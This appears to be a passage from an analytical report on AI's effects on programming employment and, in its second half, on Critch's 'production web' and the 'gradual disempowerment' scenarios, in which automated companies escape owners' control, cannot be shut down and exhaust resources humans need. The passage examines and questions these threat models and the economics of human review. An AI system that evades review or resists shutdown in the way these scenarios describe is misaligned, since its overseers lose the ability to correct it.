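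Counting releases, by contrast, may understate growth in output. A team that releases monthly will still publish 12 versions a year if each contains twice as many improvements. Bun 1.4.0, with more than 2,900 claimed fixes, and Bun 1.4.1, with 202, each count as one release. Some of the extra code may also belong to projects that haven't reached their first release.

Flat downloads are weaker evidence of a bottleneck in making software. People have limited time for apps, so developers can double the supply without anyone spending longer on a phone. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are bad or users just haven't found them yet. Their figures also leave out software that companies build for their own use, because it doesn't appear in an app store. A hospital, for example, may benefit a lot from replacing a spreadsheet with a proper scheduling program.

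Bottlenecks are therefore a good explanation for part of the gap between code and releases, and the review queues at He's company are direct evidence of one. It is uncertain how much of the gap they explain, because nobody has measured how useful the releases were.

### How cheaper software affects the demand for programmers

If each program takes less labour, the number of programmers depends on how many more programs people buy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each one percent cut in price. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, then:

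programming work, compared with before = labour per program × (old price / new price)^elasticity

Here labour per program is a fraction of its old level. Suppose AI halves the labour in each program and the price halves too:

| Elasticity of demand | Programs sold (before = 1) | Programming work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 29% less |
| 1 | 2 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 41% more |

With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as many programs. Each program needs half the labour, so total labour rises to 1.41 times what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow too little to make up for the labour saved on each program.

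The calculation assumes that the whole saving reaches customers. That may not happen, because software companies also pay for sales, computing and the AI itself, and those with few competitors can keep the saving as profit. If labour per program halves but the price falls by only a quarter, even an elasticity of 1.5 leaves 23 percent less programming work. The elasticity would have to be above 2.4 to keep the amount of work from falling.

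It also assumes that the elasticity is the same for a large price cut as for a small one, and that the extra programs need as much human labour as the rest. If agents could make the extra programs without human help, higher sales would not create jobs. More work also does not always mean more jobs, since employers can ask staff to work longer hours.

The measured change in finished software implies that the labour needed per release has fallen by much less than half. If the same developers produce 30 percent more releases, each release takes 23 percent less labour. If prices also fall by 23 percent, programming work would rise by 14 percent with a demand elasticity of 1.5 and fall by 12 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Either change would be hard to detect in employment statistics while interest rates and the rest of the economy are also changing.

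TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has been elastic enough for better tools to create more jobs for developers. It adds that automation lowers prices, improves products and makes new ones possible. People may therefore buy more software even at the old price, an effect the formula leaves out. The growth of programming since the 1950s supports this view, although cheaper computers contributed a lot to that growth. Past demand is also an uncertain guide, because companies may already have bought the most valuable software.

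*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), is similarly optimistic. Its claim that AI hasn't replaced engineers is easier to defend than its prediction that AI won't, since future tools could still take over the remaining work.

### The number of programmers since ChatGPT

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates computer programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who also design the software. In 2024 it counted about 121,000 programmers and 1.7 million developers. It projected that programmers' jobs would fall by 6 percent over the following decade, while jobs for developers and software testers would grow by about 15 percent. The outlook for "programmers" therefore depends heavily on which occupation someone means.

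*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, used a broader group that included every occupation involving a lot of programming. According to The Decoder, that is about 3.7 percent of US workers, or roughly six million people. Using the government's monthly household survey, Crane and Soto found that employment in this group kept growing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the growth rate nearly halved.

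About a third of these coders work in computer services, so a downturn in that industry could have explained the slowdown. Crane and Soto adjusted for how each industry was doing and found that growth in coder employment had still slowed. They concluded that something had affected the occupation itself around the time of ChatGPT's release. That seems early for AI to have been the main cause. The best model tested in October 2023 solved only about 2 percent of SWE-bench's problems, so early language models could replace very little of a programmer's work. Employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, but the employment figures don't show why they hired less.

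### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

A change that affects only beginners may not show up in total employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such a change in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups.

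Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs now had 89 and the others had 110. The researchers report a gap of 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. This gap combines the decline in exposed jobs with the growth in the others, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of the jobs.

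The fall itself was about 11 percent. It came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, as young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Older workers had no comparable gap, and pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses, since employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall.

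The 19 percent estimate covers many kinds of office work, not programming specifically, and a related estimate hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. But software development does follow the pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses it and customer service as its two examples of occupations where employment fell among young workers but held steady or grew among older ones.

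One possible reason is that beginners rely on knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned from, while experienced workers know things that nobody wrote down. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, and the researchers did not find the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners' work, although Anthropic used Claude to sort the conversations.

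Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case:

- When they adjust for how many people in each occupation have degrees, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9.
- Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had been falling relative to other jobs since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. By November 2022 this had only reversed a pandemic boom, but the fall then continued for more than three years.
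- In a large government survey, the difference between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

The adjustment for degrees is hard to interpret. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education or job market, the adjustment is correct.

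Unemployment among graduates has risen only modestly. Conversable Economist (2026) put the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5 percent in July, and said the gap between them and older graduates seemed to be widening. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. The ADP records weaken that argument, since they show young workers also losing ground in jobs that are exposed to AI but don't require a degree.

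### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a company that stops expanding needs fewer beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) made this argument against an earlier version of the ADP study, calling its diagnosis flawed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers barely changed. Some work that is sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The reply is not conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. In a February 2026 follow-up,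 the same researchers acknowledged that meaningful effects of AI might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in the share of young recruits. Many jobs that a language model can affect can also be done from home, where beginners get less informal help from colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They consider it premature to blame AI, because its spread is so closely tied to that of remote work. They found that the fall is more closely linked to remote work, according to the University of Warwick's summary, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

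The Harvard economist David Deming finds the timing persuasive, saying in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. The same article reports a New York Fed finding that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

In the ADP records, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the estimate only from 18 points to 15. Young workers have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and advertisements instead of payrolls. Remote work and AI could also both be contributing. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming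 argues that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read, which made them easier to automate later.

The pace of the change doesn't fit coding agents any better. The gap had reached 15 percent by July 2025 and widened by four points in the next 11 months, no faster than before, even though agents spread quickly in those months. At He's company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent, with the steepest increase after November 2025. The steady pace doesn't rule AI out, since a lasting cut in hiring would widen the gap more slowly over time because people leave the age group after four years. But most of the gap opened before agents could do much of a young programmer's job.

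Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would be a better test, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because ADP's records don't identify the companies. They compared states instead, and found that exposed young workers' employment fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most. Those states may also have more software companies and more remote work, so the comparison can't separate the three explanations.

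## The argument that competition will take companies out of human control

A company that hires fewer young programmers still has people deciding whom to hire. Some AI safety researchers think competition could take such decisions away from people, even if nobody intends it. Andrew Critch, who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, has made an influential version of this argument.

### The production web

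Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that no longer needs anyone outside it. The first version goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flow, working methods and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
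2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.
3. Companies that keep people making the decisions fall behind, so the others automate as well.
4. Automated companies make deals faster. Those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers that use robots, until together they can supply everything they need.
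5. Software and robots replace almost all the remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages.
6. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can't follow the money. Board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
7. People eventually agree that the companies are dangerous, but by then they depend on them and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

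For most of the story people are better off, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone.

In the second version, coding assistants replace engineers first and management software comes later, which is closer to what has happened since 2021. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules grow faster, and the others relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

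Critch argues that the outcome does not depend on who takes which step. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if the person in front changes or someone wanders off. Correcting one AI system or closing one company would therefore not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people will gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his personal judgement rather than a calculation from any measured trend.

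### How people could lose economic influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about the economy, culture and governments. They begin by noting that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Companies serve people mainly because people have money to spend, and most people get it by working.

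If AI did most of the work, less of the money would go to workers. People would also lose ways to pressure companies, because a strike does nothing to a company without staff and a consumer boycott does little to one that sells mostly to other companies.

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons for companies to hand over more work and authority to AI. Competitors may do it first. AI systems work around the clock, and companies can copy them for the cost of the computing. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but not for software. People also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. A company that trains fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced managers later, although it is still disputed whether AI caused the recent fall in young people's employment.

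In the paper's milder outcome, people remain rich through investments or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become too expensive. Companies and governments following their ordinary incentives could be enough to produce either outcome, even if no AI system seeks power.

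### The case for automated companies

Other writers think automated companies would be better run. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines AI that can do basically anything a person can. A company could then make as many copies of its best manager as its computers could run. Patel suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai. The copies would pass everything they learned to a central AI, whereas the human Pichai depends on filtered reports. He thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that central AI, because one strategic insight might earn billions.

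Patel also expects successful automated companies to copy themselves. A human company can't reproduce its culture and experience in a second company, but an automated one could do so by copying its software. He gives his essay a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

A company that copies a good manager also copies the manager's mistakes. Suppose 100 department heads each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging a change in demand. If their judgements are independent, on average about five departments get it wrong. If all 100 heads are copies that see the same information, there is a 5 percent chance that every department gets it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second company is much more likely to go bankrupt. Seymour Cash and Claudius had a small version of this problem in Anthropic's shop.

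Small businesses may have more to gain from AI than Google does. A company with sales of $500 million can easily afford to pay a finance director $100,000, but a restaurant with sales of $500,000 can't. For a few thousand dollars a year, software that checks invoices and forecasts cash would give the restaurant help it never had, without replacing anyone.

Leif Weatherby of New York University argues in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite* that executives are a more logical target for automation than workers. Modern AI grew out of mathematical methods for finding the best choice for a given goal, and making such choices is supposed to be an executive's job. Industrial machines replaced manual work and left a clear line between workers and managers. Weatherby sees no such line between an analyst's spreadsheet and the chief executive's decisions, so automation can spread up the company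 hierarchy. The savings could, in principle, go to the staff.

Weatherby says he is not proposing a policy and doesn't expect companies to abolish chief executives, but he imagines shareholders replacing one with a kind of commissioner, "a politician rather than a manager". Such a person would still spend the day talking to people, as the chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study did. Weatherby therefore makes a stronger case that software could take over an executive's analysis than that it could take over the whole job.

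### What human approval costs

Suppose a company's software makes 1,000 decisions a day about refunds, prices and orders, and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. Each reviewer has to judge 96 decisions a day, which makes careless approval likely. At $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $4,200 a day, or $1 million over 250 working days.

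The company can pay for this, check a selection or stop reviewing. To compare the options, suppose the 20 largest decisions involve 60 percent of the money, mistakes are equally common in large and small decisions, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes they see:

| Policy | Hours of review per day | Cost per day | Share of the money in bad decisions that review saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 83 | $4,167 | 80% |
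| Review the 20 largest | 1.7 | $83 | 48% |
| Review 50 at random | 4.2 | $208 | 4% |
| Review none | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Reviewing the 20 largest decisions gives more than half the benefit of full review for 2 percent of the cost. The random sample saves little money directly, but it can reveal a mistake that the software keeps making. One person could do both in about six hours, so a company that can't afford full review can still review some decisions.

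For a single decision, review pays for itself when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

Each review costs $4.17. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, a review is worth the money only if a mistake would cost the company more than about $520. If better software is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about $5,200. A company that wants to maximise its profit will therefore review fewer decisions as its software improves, even if it has no competitors.

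The formula also leaves out losses that fall on other people. When Uber wrongly closes a driver's account, the driver loses much more than Uber does, so Uber has too little reason to check. Laws that require human review can correct this, but the danger of losing human control is greatest where mistakes harm nobody inside the company.

Approval adds little delay when decisions are few and large. If an acquisition takes a year to prepare, a two-week board review adds about 4 percent to the time. But if software cut the preparation to two weeks, the review would take half the total time, and the pressure to shorten it would grow. In practice, much of that year is spent negotiating and waiting for regulators, which faster analysis wouldn't shorten.

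### Whether slower companies would disappear

Spending $1 million a year on reviewers takes 1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $100 million, but 20 percent at one with sales of $5 million. Even a lasting disadvantage may take a long time to matter. If two companies start with equal sales, and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other keeps its reviewers and grows by 9 percent, the slower company still has 45 percent of their combined sales after 20 years. If the faster company grows by 30 percent instead, the slower one has only 15 percent after ten years. The production web scenario depends on a gap in growth rates closer to the second example.

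A commenter on Critch's post objects that the story assumes companies always make the most efficient change. The commenter argues that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may dislike automation enough to go elsewhere.

Companies may reduce human review before any competitor forces them to. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew, but the pressure came from the company's own target.

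Owners would not necessarily lose control even if every company automated its management. Software that faithfully served shareholders would also make fast deals with other automated companies, but it would pay dividends and stop when told to. The companies in Critch's story behave differently because training has given their software goals that nobody can read. The story therefore depends on flawed software as well as competition.

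Competition could still make the flaws more dangerous. Suppose every board reviews its management software once a week to correct the software's priorities. If one board switches to monthly reviews and gains a small advantage, the others may follow, even though they would all have preferred weekly reviews. After several cuts like this, a small difference between the board's goals and the software's has much longer to grow. Better methods of making AI follow its owners' intentions would weaken this argument considerably, because missing a review would then matter less.

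### Owners, lenders and courts

The law in places such as Delaware still requires human directors, who can replace the software. In 2026 Andon Labs changed the model behind Luna within months. Replacing the system would be harder at a company that had dismissed everyone who knew how to run it. If switching would lose $50 million in sales, the board might keep an old system that wasted $3 million a year. The replacement would also face the same competitors.

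Copies of one AI might work together without the conflicts of interest that human employees have, but Patel accepts that owners would still have a serious problem, because the AI running the company would know almost everything about it and outside shareholders would know almost nothing. He expects the market to act as a check, since a company that misjudges its customers loses money. This protects customers and competitors better than shareholders, who may learn of the problem only after the company has lost their money.

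Outsiders could also insist on human control. A bank may want a person to guarantee a loan, an insurer may ask who checks the software, and a court needs someone to pay damages. If these demands apply to every company, companies that keep people in charge don't fall behind. Something similar happened in financial trading. *The Automatic Corporation*, a short essay that imagines a company run entirely by software, cites high-frequency trading firms as a limited precedent and points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Afterwards, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses in trading for shares whose price moved too fast, and because the pauses applied to all traders, nobody lost business by accepting them.

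Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more such rules cost companies, the harder companies will try to get round them. A company could pay someone to sign documents without understanding them, and this review would be little more than symbolic, as the Amsterdam judges found Uber's to be. Countries could also compete by offering looser rules, as in Critch's third version.

These are good reasons to doubt that rules alone would work, but lenders and insurers have their own money at risk. An automated bank would still lose money on unpaid loans, so it would have reason to refuse a company whose accounts it couldn't check. Critch doesn't explain why such a bank would lend anyway.

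### Hayek, Knight and the limits of software

Two older economic arguments suggest that some of a manager's work might stay human. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shop assistant may notice that a regular customer is unhappy, or a foreman may know which machine is about to fail.

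*The Automatic Corporation* makes the opposite claim about software. In a human company, top managers lack information from the shop floor, and employees don't see how their work affects the company. An algorithm could use both kinds of information at once. Patel's central AI would do the same by absorbing what its copies learn.

But software can use only recorded information. Sensors and customer messages already capture part of what the foreman and the shop assistant know, and they will probably capture more. Employees may keep the rest to themselves, especially if they expect the software to replace them. Hayek's argument is therefore a stronger objection to running a huge company from one centre than to automation itself. A company could let a separate agent make each branch's decisions, which would meet much of his objection without putting a person in charge.

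In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer can use records of past fires to estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether customers will want a product unlike any before it. Knight thought profit was the reward for making such judgements and bearing the consequences.

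A language model can make a judgement of this kind too, and a person, who has no reliable odds either, may not be any better at it. But software has no money of its own to lose, so someone else has to bear the loss and will usually want a say in the decision. This supports keeping human owners more than keeping human managers. Knight also argued that the crucial decision in a large organisation is choosing who will make the other decisions. A board that chooses between management systems would still be making that decision, provided it could tell a good system from a bad one.

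### Resistance outside the market

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including feedback that makes the loss of control worse but leaving out feedback that could slow it down. As a result, society in these scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of automated companies could lead to political conflict well before the companies were able to take over.

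The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue but expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The record so far supports both sides. California and the EU restricted dismissal by software, but California left out gig workers and most EU countries missed their deadline.

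### What had happened by late 2026

| Part of the argument | Evidence that would support it | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes decisions as well as giving advice | More major decisions and spending without human approval | Software assigned Uber's rides and set fares, and agents ran small businesses, but people kept many of the major decisions |
| Companies that keep human approval fall behind | Slower growth or more failures than at similar automated companies | No fair comparison, heavy losses at Andon Market and mixed, unaudited results at Skyfall |
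| Automated companies trade mainly with each other | A rising share of sales with agents on both sides | The agent-run shops sold to people |
| Owners can't take back control | Failed or very expensive attempts to replace a system | Andon Labs changed Luna's model, and Ratliff changed his agents' instructions |

The evidence is strongest for software making routine decisions and weakest for owners losing control. One would expect this pattern early in Critch's story, so the absence of a production web in 2026 is only weak evidence against the story. The businesses that agents ran were also far too small to show how hard it would be to replace the software at a company with thousands of employees.

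Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. There appear to be no regular statistics on any of these. Companies would also have to agree on definitions, since a manager who approves 96 AI recommendations a day could count as making all of those decisions or almost none.

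Comparing similar companies would be the best test of the competitive pressure. If companies that stopped reviewing small decisions grew faster, while those that stopped reviewing large ones had more expensive failures, competition would favour partial over full automation. If companies without any human approval consistently grew faster and failed no more often, Critch's argument would be much stronger.

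A board could test its control of the company by running part of it without the management software for a week each year and recording the lost sales. If the loss grew every year, the board would know that the software was becoming harder to replace, and it would find out while it could still afford to keep people who knew how to do the work.
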